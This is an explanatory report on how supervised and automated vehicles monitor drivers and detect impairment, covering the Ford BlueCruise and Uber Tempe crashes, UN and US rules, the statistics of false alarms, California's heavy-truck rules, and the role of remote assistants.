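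Newer systems add a camera aimed at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software estimates head pose, the direction the face points, from the position of features such as the nose and the corners of the eyes, and it estimates gaze from the pupils. To detect drowsiness, it can measure how much of the time the eyelids cover most of the pupil, since tired people blink slowly and their eyelids droop before they fall asleep.

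| Signal | What it shows | Who can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Force on the wheel | A sleeper with a hand resting on the wheel; a driver who attaches a weight |
| Head pose | Which way the face points | A sleeper who sits upright; a driver who lowers only their eyes |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | A daydreamer; a driver who holds a phone in line with the road |
| Eyelid closure | Sleep and some drowsiness | A drunk driver with open eyes; possibly anyone in dark glasses |
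| Steering pattern | Weaving and late corrections | Anyone, while the software is steering |

Dark lenses that block infrared hide the eyes, so the software can rely only on head pose. But both drivers in sunglasses were slumped over, which a camera can detect without seeing their eyes, so the sunglasses may be only part of the explanation.

The last row of the table is a particular problem for supervised cars. Ford has a separate feature that looks for drowsiness in the way a person steers. It works only while the driver is steering by hand, so it stops when the driver turns on the automation and has less to do. The camera system on the Fords that crashed in 2024 was designed to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication.

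These systems usually warn the driver before taking stronger measures. In those Fords, looking away from the road for five seconds triggered an alert, usually a message with a chime. If the driver did not look up, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally braked to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it had lost the lane markings. Some systems also lock drivers out of the automation for a time if they repeatedly ignore warnings.

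An automatic stop protects against an unconscious driver better than repeated chimes do. Lockout is harder to judge because it penalises people who misuse the system but also leaves a driver who keeps nodding off to steer by hand.

### Eyes forward, mind elsewhere

The two Ford crashes show that a driver can pass a camera check without supervising the car. Both cars were Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, and both hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total.

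In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds could reset the system's five-second timer, so the system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning then. It had warned him twice in the half minute before the crash. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

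The Philadelphia driver was drunk. Investigators estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 per cent, and her car was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The monitoring system recorded her looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her eyes open and what looks like a phone in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel.

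NTSB investigators then sat a person in the driver's position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held on top of the wheel. The software consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column, facing the driver, so it cannot capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

A better camera position could solve the phone problem, but it would not help much with drivers who look at the road but have stopped expecting to act. In an experiment that the NTSB cites, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. The car steered almost perfectly for about half an hour until an obstacle lay in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 21 of the 76 hit the obstacle, mostly because they expected the car to deal with it. Every common monitoring signal would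 have missed many of those 21 drivers.

Reliable automatic braking would reduce the need for monitoring, since it works the same way whoever is in the driver's seat. Neither Ford braked before its crash. A US rule issued in 2024 requires new cars to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and the NTSB thinks such a system would have prevented the Philadelphia deaths if the car had kept to the speed limit. But Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA proposed in late November 2026 to move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, because the technology had progressed less than the agency expected.

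### What the rules require

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. Europe, Japan and many other places apply United Nations vehicle regulations, two of which deal with the person in an automated car.

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways. The driver must be in the seat, belted and "available". The car may treat the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs of this, such as blinking, a deliberate head or body movement, or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must give a warning at once, and issue a takeover request if 15 seconds pass without a response. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. The car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it starts to stop by itself, though it can act sooner after a severe failure.

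On the slowest permitted timetable, a driver could fall asleep just after a blink and the car would continue for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before it began to stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, it would cover about two kilometres in that time. This is tolerable at Level 3 because the software is doing all of the driving, but it would be reckless in a Level 2 car.

The regulation tests for much less than fitness. A drunk person still blinks, moves and touches the controls, so someone well over the limit could count as "available" for an entire journey. The regulation leaves the sobriety of Level 3 users to drink-driving law and the police.

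UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, requires cars with Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is physically and visually engaged. The original version required a warning within five seconds if the driver's hands left the wheel or their eyes left the road. The warnings then escalate, and if the driver still does not respond, the car must make a controlled stop. If the driver is persistently disengaged, the car must also prevent the system from being turned back on for the rest of the trip. A sleeping driver with closed eyes should fail the visual test quickly, but the Philadelphia driver might well have passed it.

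The European Union has a separate rule on distraction that applies whether or not the automation is on. Since July 2026, every new car has needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns them when they are distracted. Above 50 km/h, it must warn a driver who has looked down, towards their lap or a low screen, for about three and a half seconds. The rule does not require the car to slow down or stop.

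Euro NCAP, a European organisation that publishes safety ratings, sets stricter criteria. They are voluntary, though manufacturers want the stars. According to the NTSB, a car needs eye tracking to earn a top rating, and its system must detect:

- a single look away from the road of more than three seconds;
- repeated glances that add up to ten seconds away within any thirty, with the count returning to zero only after two full seconds of looking at the road;
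- a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

The second criterion would probably have caught the San Antonio driver, who looked away for at least 14 seconds of his last 30. The third describes roughly what the Philadelphia driver was doing. Euro NCAP has also treated eyes that stay closed for several seconds as sleep. Its 2026 scheme gives credit to cars that recognise signs of impairment and respond to them. A car can earn this credit by analysing the driver's behaviour without measuring alcohol, so a good score does not mean it can detect whether its driver is over the limit.

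### Ratings and road tests

In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation systems. It rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor, including both of Tesla's. Its testers check, among other things, whether a car detects that the driver is holding a phone-sized block, and whether it registers a weight on the wheel as a hand. None of the 14 met all of the monitoring requirements. IIHS thought Ford's came close, which seems at odds with the NTSB's findings, although the two crashes had happened only weeks before the ratings came out.

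Those ratings are out of date because manufacturers have changed their software many times since. Newer evidence is less complete, but it isn't reassuring. One example is the NTSB's experiment with the phone, and another is a June 2026 Carscoops report that a ten-dollar doll's head was fooling Tesla's camera. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, also rates these systems, but its assessments of some vehicles differ from those of IIHS, so buyers don't yet have a single agreed score to rely on.

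How people respond to monitoring matters as much as what the sensors can detect. In a study that IIHS reported in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla on Autopilot for a little over 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds by nudging the wheel. This might show that the warnings worked, or that drivers had learned the easiest way to silence them. Research that the NTSB cites found that drivers did more things unrelated to driving when they used later versions of a system, which could steer for longer without interruption. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving.

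Regulators have tried to strengthen driver monitoring in cars already sold. Tesla recalled about two million US cars in 2023 to improve Autopilot's checks on drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after counting 467 Autopilot crashes and 14 deaths, according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*. The agency then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

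### Measuring alcohol

A camera might detect the effects of heavy drinking, but a chemical test is more direct. Courts in many countries already order convicted drink-drivers to fit an interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Few sober people would accept doing this every morning, so engineers have been working on sensors that require no effort from the driver. In the United States, NHTSA and the car industry have jointly funded much of this work since 2008.

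**Breath sensors** draw in air from around the driver and shine infrared light through it. Alcohol and carbon dioxide absorb different wavelengths, so the sensor can measure both. People exhale carbon dioxide at a fairly predictable concentration, so its level in the sample shows how far the cabin air has diluted the breath, and the software can then estimate the concentration of alcohol in undiluted breath. It is difficult to make sure that the breath is the driver's, because a sober person driving late at night may be taking drunk passengers home.

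**Touch sensors** shine near-infrared light into a fingertip and analyse the light that returns, because alcohol in the tissue changes its spectrum. A manufacturer could build one into the start button. The reading would then come from whoever pressed the button, which could still be a sober passenger.

Behavioural systems look for signs such as weaving, slow reactions and unusual eye movements. They could in principle detect impairment from cannabis, illness or exhaustion, which an alcohol sensor misses. The Philadelphia driver had cannabis in her blood as well as alcohol. But behaviour is an indirect sign of intoxication, and much of it disappears in a supervised car. When software keeps the car in its lane, the steering data is the same whether the person in the seat is drunk or sober.

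A test at the start of a trip misses a driver who drinks on the way. It can also miss someone who has just finished a drink, since they may be under the limit during the test and over it twenty minutes later. Continuous breath sampling would catch more of these people, but the car would then need a way to respond if it detected a drunk driver at 70 mph.

### A mandate without a rule

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021, requires the US Department of Transportation to mandate technology that prevents impaired driving in all new passenger cars. The technology must "passively" monitor the driver's performance for signs of impairment, passively detect a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more, or do both. If it detects impairment or a level that high, it must prevent or limit the car's operation. The word "passively" appears to rule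 out a tube that the driver has to blow into, but may allow a sensor in a button that the driver presses anyway. The requirement applies whether or not the car has any automation.

Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule, which could be extended by up to three years. Manufacturers would have two to three years after the rule was issued to comply. NHTSA has issued only an advance notice, in January 2024, which asked the public how such a rule might work. The agency received more than 18,000 comments and planned to finish analysing them by November 2026, but gave no date for a proposal. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an article critical of the mandate, it had still issued no rule in late October. If it issued one now, manufacturers would not have to comply until about the end of 2028.

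The delay has several causes. NHTSA is often late. In December 2024 it still had 19 rules outstanding that Congress had ordered, and its staff has since fallen from a peak of 790 to 554, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). It also has to write a standard that some technology can meet. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's failure to meet the deadline "continues to expose the public to dangers posed by impaired drivers." In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes that involved at least one drunk driver. The statute cites an IIHS estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year, assuming that nearly every car has it and that it works.

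Opponents call the mandate a "kill switch". The phrase has some basis, because Congress did order a machine in the car that can stop its owner from driving, with no officer or judge involved. But the statute does not require a remote connection or give the police any access, and no rule will be in force in 2027. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, and Consumer Reports were therefore right to reject, in July 2026, the popular claim that the government will be able to turn off people's cars remotely from 2027.

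The privacy objection is stronger. A manufacturer could process the images or breath readings inside the car and then delete them. Supporters say a good rule would require this, but Section 24220 does not. BlueCruise has no such requirement either, and Ford's data programme sends records of eyes-off-road warnings, along with speed and location, to the company's servers. Owners have to consent before they first use the system, although they can opt out later. A record of suspected drunkenness would be much more useful to an insurer or a divorce lawyer than a record of eyes-off-road warnings.

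The objection about reliability is the hardest to answer. A false alarm could strand a sober person at a remote trailhead or in the path of a wildfire. Regulators could reduce the harm by allowing a second test, an emergency override or a low-speed mode, but each of these also gives a drunk driver another way to drive. The word "limit" in the statute seems to leave room for such measures.

### False alarms

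The reliability objection depends on arithmetic that catches many people out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that drivers make 10,000 trips and are impaired on 100 of them. A sensor detects 95 per cent of impaired drivers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sober ones. It will produce

0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 false alarms.

So slightly more than half of the drivers it stops are sober, even though the sensor is right about 99 per cent of the time. The reason is that there are 99 sober trips for every impaired one, and a small share of a large group can outnumber a large share of a small group. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Lowering the false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal:

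| False alarms among sober trips (assumed) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1 | 99% |

Improving detection helps much less. If the sensor detected all 100 impaired drivers but still wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 49 to 50 per cent.

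The assumed rate of one impaired trip in a hundred may be too high. NHTSA's 2013–14 roadside survey found that about 1.5 per cent of drivers on weekend nights had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more. Drink-driving is most common on those nights, so the average over all trips is surely lower. If one trip in a thousand were impaired, the first sensor would give about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Outside bars at two in the morning, where perhaps one driver in ten is drunk, 91 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

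NHTSA has warned that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy could make millions of mistakes a year, Fix reports. If 15 million new cars each make 1,000 trips a year (assumed but realistic figures) and the sensor errs on one trip in a thousand, it makes 15 million errors in the first year. That is about one per owner, which most people would probably tolerate if they only had to wait a minute and try again, but not if they needed a tow truck. Accuracy is also a poor target for a rule, because if one trip in a thousand is impaired, a broken sensor that passes everyone is 99.9 per cent accurate. A useful standard would set separate limits for missed drunk drivers and for wrongly stopped sober ones.

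If the 194 drivers flagged by the first sensor took a second, independent test with the same error rates, about 90 of the 95 drunk drivers would fail again, but only one of the 99 sober ones would. But real tests are rarely independent. Alcohol vapour from a passenger or hand sanitiser could affect two breath readings in the same way, so the second test should take a different kind of reading, such as one from a fingertip.

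The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds. A chime that is wrong half the time does little harm and might still persuade some drunk drivers to reconsider. Refusing to start the car requires performance much closer to the bottom row of the table. The manufacturer of a Level 2 car might compromise by disabling only the automation. That would spare sober drivers most of the inconvenience, but drunk drivers could still set off, and they would have no help from the software.

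## Safety drivers, truck attendants and remote staff

An employer can check the staff who supervise its automated vehicles far more closely than a carmaker can check its customers. In 2018 Uber was testing automated cars in Arizona with safety operators, people it employed to sit behind the wheel and intervene if the software made a mistake. It had a drug-testing policy for them and a camera aimed at each one, but it rarely ran the tests or watched the recordings.

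### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

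| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
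| 1.2 | Detects a bicycle fully in its path; begins a one-second pause without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still pausing | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early but did not predict her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary while she was moving. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber deliberately included the one-second pause to avoid violent braking at false alarms. The company relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software did not alert her until the pause was over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent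 a collision, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe.

An attentive operator would probably have had enough time. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the crash site 243 feet ahead on a lit road. At 44 mph it was covering 64.5 feet per second, and police found that it could brake at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. The distance it needed to stop was therefore

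64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet.

That left 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice Herzberg and fully apply the brakes. The NTSB used a more cautious figure of 1.9 seconds from the same point and still concluded that an attentive operator could likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she did so 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time. On her first lap of the route she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on another, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

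She was fit by the usual legal measures. She had a valid licence, had completed a three-week course that covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier. She had seven hours available for sleep the night before. A police drug expert who examined her at the scene found no grounds for a test, and Uber never asked for one, although its policy required it. The NTSB ruled out licensing, experience, impairment and fatigue as factors, so a law requiring a licensed, sober and rested person in the car would have made no difference.

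### What Uber did with its operators

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave the note-taking to the person behind the wheel, who could now do it on a tablet, so that the company could run more cars. The change removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator another reason to look away from the road. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably also have deterred most people from watching television for half an hour at work.

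Camera recordings could have taken the place of a witness, but Uber's managers usually checked them only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The managers therefore knew that operators broke the policy, but they could not tell from these checks how often. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

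The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and did not depend on her. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a dummy on a test track. Uber later made the two systems work together. It also put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the operator looks away.

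An Arizona executive order signed 17 days before the crash required companies testing empty cars to file a statement that the cars met certain safety conditions. It required no such statement for a car with a person inside, so Uber filed nothing. A statement would have achieved little anyway, since the state had no process for verifying it.

The crash shows that a safety operator's value depends on the employer's supervision, and that designers may leave out other safeguards because they count on the operator. A single crash can't show how often operators prevent crashes, and nobody has published a reliable count.

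### Who answered for it

Maricopa County's prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. The Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). That decision removed the conflict of interest, and the case returned to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer said a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only".

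*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona law journal article, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That objection is fair for an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but it is a weaker defence of Vasquez, who had working controls and seconds of clear view. She therefore only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control. But Uber chose to use a single operator, build in the silent pause and leave the recordings unwatched, and only Vasquez was held criminally responsible.

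### The bills to keep a driver in the truck

California's 2018 regulations barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from public roads. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began to consider lifting the ban in January 2023, Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry introduced AB 316, which would have required a "human safety operator" in every automated vehicle above roughly that weight. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2023), the operator had to be trained to operate and shut off the vehicle and meet all federal and state qualifications for driving it. For large trucks, federal law requires medical certificates and drug tests and limits working hours. AB 316 therefore covered fitness more fully than most presence requirements do, but it did not address attention.

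The unions' safety case began with the trucks' weight, because firefighters can move a stalled car but not an 80,000-pound truck. A truck that braked hard for no reason on a freeway could cause a mass-casualty crash, and hackers might turn one into a weapon. The analysis also mentions that truck drivers must carry fire extinguishers, which nobody would be there to use if the cab were empty.

The Tempe crash weakens the case for relying on a person to correct a sudden error after hours of watching. A human on board is much more plausible for putting out a fire, setting out warning triangles, talking to the police or driving a stalled truck to the shoulder. Someone doing these tasks has minutes to act and doesn't need to have watched the road beforehand. A roadside crew could do some of them too, but only after it arrived.

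The other main argument was about jobs, and the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, made it openly. In a statement supporting a later bill, the Teamsters (2025) said that lawmakers have "an obligation to support workers and middle-class jobs". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, estimated in a study that full adoption of autonomous trucks could put about 461,000 long-distance drivers out of work, presumably across the country, and create 2,400 jobs in California. The study expected the layoffs to be slow and the drivers to find short-distance work, assuming that nobody automates those trips. Other research that the committee cites found that 40 per cent of the long-haul workers interviewed lived in rural areas, which may be far from the new jobs. The president of the American Trucking Associations told Congress that autonomous trucks would not displace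 drivers, according to Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*. The industry's own estimates make that hard to believe, although turnover in long-haul trucking is close to 100 per cent a year, so companies could cut many jobs by not replacing people who leave.

The two sides disagreed about whether AB 316 was a ban. Aguiar-Curry said that requiring a safety operator did not prevent companies from testing and deploying trucks anywhere in the state, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association called the bill a permanent ban, according to Truckers News' *CA governor vetos bill requiring drivers in autonomous trucks*. The bill would not have banned autonomous trucks legally, but it would have come close to doing so commercially. Labour accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the cost of trucking. A truck with a paid operator saves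 none of that and must still stop when the operator reaches the legal limit on hours.

The industry's best argument was that the legislature had already given the decision to the DMV and should let it judge the evidence. The committee's staff doubted that the agency was tough enough, since it had never suspended a permit because of how a company's cars behaved.

### Two vetoes and a new rulebook

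Governor Newsom vetoed AB 316 in September 2023. He called it "unnecessary" because existing law already gave the state enough authority, StateScoop reported, and he told the state's labour agency to study how to soften the effect on jobs. Ten days later, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet in San Francisco. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the crash. Supporters of the veto could cite the DMV's response as evidence that existing law was enough, while critics could reply that it came only after someone had been badly hurt.

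Aguiar-Curry tried again with AB 2286, which would also have required the DMV to report on whether the legislature should keep, change or remove the operator requirement. Newsom (2024) vetoed this bill too. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, he noted that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of heavy automated vehicles and cited draft DMV rules that would restrict such vehicles to roads with speed limits of 50 mph or higher.

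Her third bill, AB 33, dropped the weight threshold and covered automated vehicles that deliver goods to homes or businesses. The Assembly passed it 57 to 7 in May 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025). LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) shows that it passed two Senate committees before a senator had it moved to the inactive file that September.

The DMV's new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, allow heavy trucks to operate with nobody on board. The rules no longer include the 50 mph condition. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), heavy trucks must instead keep off local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, unless the roads are on a direct route between depots, warehouses and similar places. The trucks still may not carry hazardous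 materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, or do household removals.

The rules require a human at first. A manufacturer must test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can deploy them commercially. Only 100,000 miles of each phase have to be in California. The full mileage is enough to expose gross failures but too low to measure the risk of deaths. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a truck as safe as the average vehicle would be expected to cause 0.005 deaths in half a million miles. The DMV also demands a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and will have to rely mostly on it to judge safety. If a company's vehicles later perform badly, the DMV can order a person back into them.

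I think this is a better use of safety drivers than AB 316's. The software is most likely to err during testing, and the requirement ends once the company has evidence to replace it. But it doesn't help the union's members. The California Teamsters sued several state agencies over the rules in August 2026 (DiFeliciantonio, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, 2026). Lawmakers in Sacramento and Washington have also promised to overturn them, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

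### People on board whom no law requires

Aurora began commercial truck runs between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, which Texas law allowed. Within weeks it put a person back at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. EVMagz, a trade site, called these people "safety operators", but Aurora called them observers and said that its software remained responsible for all the driving, including pulling over after a fault. Aurora said the observer wasn't necessary for safety, and it planned to run trucks from another manufacturer without one in 2026.

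The observer could physically have taken over, because they sat within reach of an ordinary steering wheel and pedals. But they should not be relied on to do so if they had no duty to watch the road.

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, its monitors sat in the front passenger seat, where they had no steering wheel or pedals. They could tell the car to stop or pull over through the touchscreen, and passengers' videos showed some of them with a hand near the door-release button, which many viewers took to be an emergency stop. A stop button helps if the car is creeping towards a barrier, but is little use if it needs to steer away from an oncoming truck. Tesla moved the monitors to the driver's seat for motorway trips that September, which suggests that it saw this limitation. In January 2026 it began carrying some Austin passengers with nobody from the company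 on board. In California, where it had no permit for driverless rides, its service used a human driver with the same supervised software that Tesla owners have.

Voluntary attendants are informative because companies pay for them even though no law requires them. Engineers may expect errors, a supplier may fear a lawsuit, or passengers may want someone with them. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so it would help if regulators asked companies what the attendants are instructed to do.

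### Advising and driving from a distance

A vehicle with nobody inside usually still has staff supporting it remotely. California's 2026 rules divide these staff into remote drivers, who do some or all of the driving in real time, and remote assistants, who give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal while the software continues to drive.

Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a van and cannot determine whether the van is parked or waiting at a light. It sends camera images to a remote assistant, who answers that the van is parked. The robotaxi then plans its own route around the van and brakes for a cyclist if one appears. A remote driver, by contrast, would steer the robotaxi around the van over a network connection, and a delay or lost signal could cause a crash.

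| Person | What they can do | Time they usually have |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety operator | Steer, brake, switch off the automation | Seconds |
| Aurora's observer | Reach the wheel and pedals, with no driving duty | Seconds |
| Tesla's passenger-seat monitor | Order a stop | Seconds |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake over a network | Seconds, less the network delay |
| Remote assistant | Answer questions, suggest a route or goal | As long as the vehicle can safely wait |

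Germany's Level 4 law centres on the advisory role. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. When the vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve, it must propose a manoeuvre and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without help. Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025.

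The remote supervisor's role is the most sensible human role in any of these laws, because it gives people a defined question and the information to answer it. It also avoids the vigilance decrement (the decline in attention during long monitoring), since the vehicle calls the supervisor. But the vehicle will not call anyone if its software misinterprets the scene with high confidence.

### Licences and the Philippines

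At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer where its remote assistants worked. Some were in the Philippines. Markey said this created safety and security risks, and he objected to sending driving-related jobs abroad. Waymo replied that its assistants give guidance and do not drive the cars. It later told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, and that roughly half of the assistants were in the Philippines. It also said that a team in the United States handled collisions and calls from the police.

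California requires remote drivers and assistants to hold a valid driving licence, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts. Remote drivers also need three years' experience, a clean record and the right class of licence for the vehicle. Remote drivers of heavy trucks have the same limits on hours as drivers in the cab. Other remote drivers have no limit, as the California Assembly Transportation Committee points out, although taxi drivers may not work more than 12 hours in 24 without a long break. Fatigue surely matters as much for remote drivers as for drivers inside a vehicle.

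Requiring a licence makes sense for a remote driver, even though the road test takes place in a real car with no network delay. A remote assistant needs to know road rules and recognise hazards, which a licensing test partly covers. But ordinary driving tests don't cover reading an unfamiliar street from several camera views, answering quickly while other cars wait, or noticing when the software has misinterpreted the scene. In January 2026 an assistant in Michigan, responding to a query from a Waymo in Austin, wrongly said that a school bus's warning signals were off, and the car passed the stopped bus, according to a preliminary federal report. Markey's objection to foreign licences is reasonable, but an American licence is only slightly better evidence that someone can do the job. A regulator would learn much more from a test on recorded scenes from the city in question, repeated every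 few months.

Waymo's figures come to about 43 cars per assistant. The assistants respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an assistant would be busy for about 21 minutes an hour. If a single event caused all 43 cars to send requests at once, the last would wait about 21 minutes.

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A fixed ratio of cars to staff would be a crude safeguard, because the number of requests staff receive depends on the software and the event. California instead regulates response time. Since July 2026, companies must answer calls from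 emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. A phone call can test compliance, but a person who answers quickly may still be unable to move a hundred cars.

### Treating the company as the driver

A legislature can also hold the company, rather than an individual, responsible for how its vehicles drive. Texas has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the operator for traffic-law purposes since 2017. California's AB 1777, a 2024 law, goes less far. It lets the police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a manufacturer when its car breaks a traffic rule. The notices began in July 2026 under the statute, although the California Assembly Transportation Committee gives the start date as January.

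The procedure relies heavily on the manufacturer. An officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and it is unclear how they could check that the notice arrived. The law specifies no penalty, whereas a human who runs a red light pays a fine and may eventually lose their licence.

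California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the notices as a source of "visibility and accountability". They provide visibility if companies forward them. Accountability depends on the DMV's new powers to reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, which are easier to use than its old options of suspending a permit or doing nothing. By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only two manufacturers.

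In principle, holding the company responsible should work better than blaming an attendant. Prosecuting Vasquez could at most teach other operators to watch the road, while a manufacturer that corrects its software changes every car it runs. The manufacturer also controls staffing, cameras and training. However, a company doesn't have the personal stake of someone who could be hurt in the crash, and a large one may treat small fines as a cost of business.

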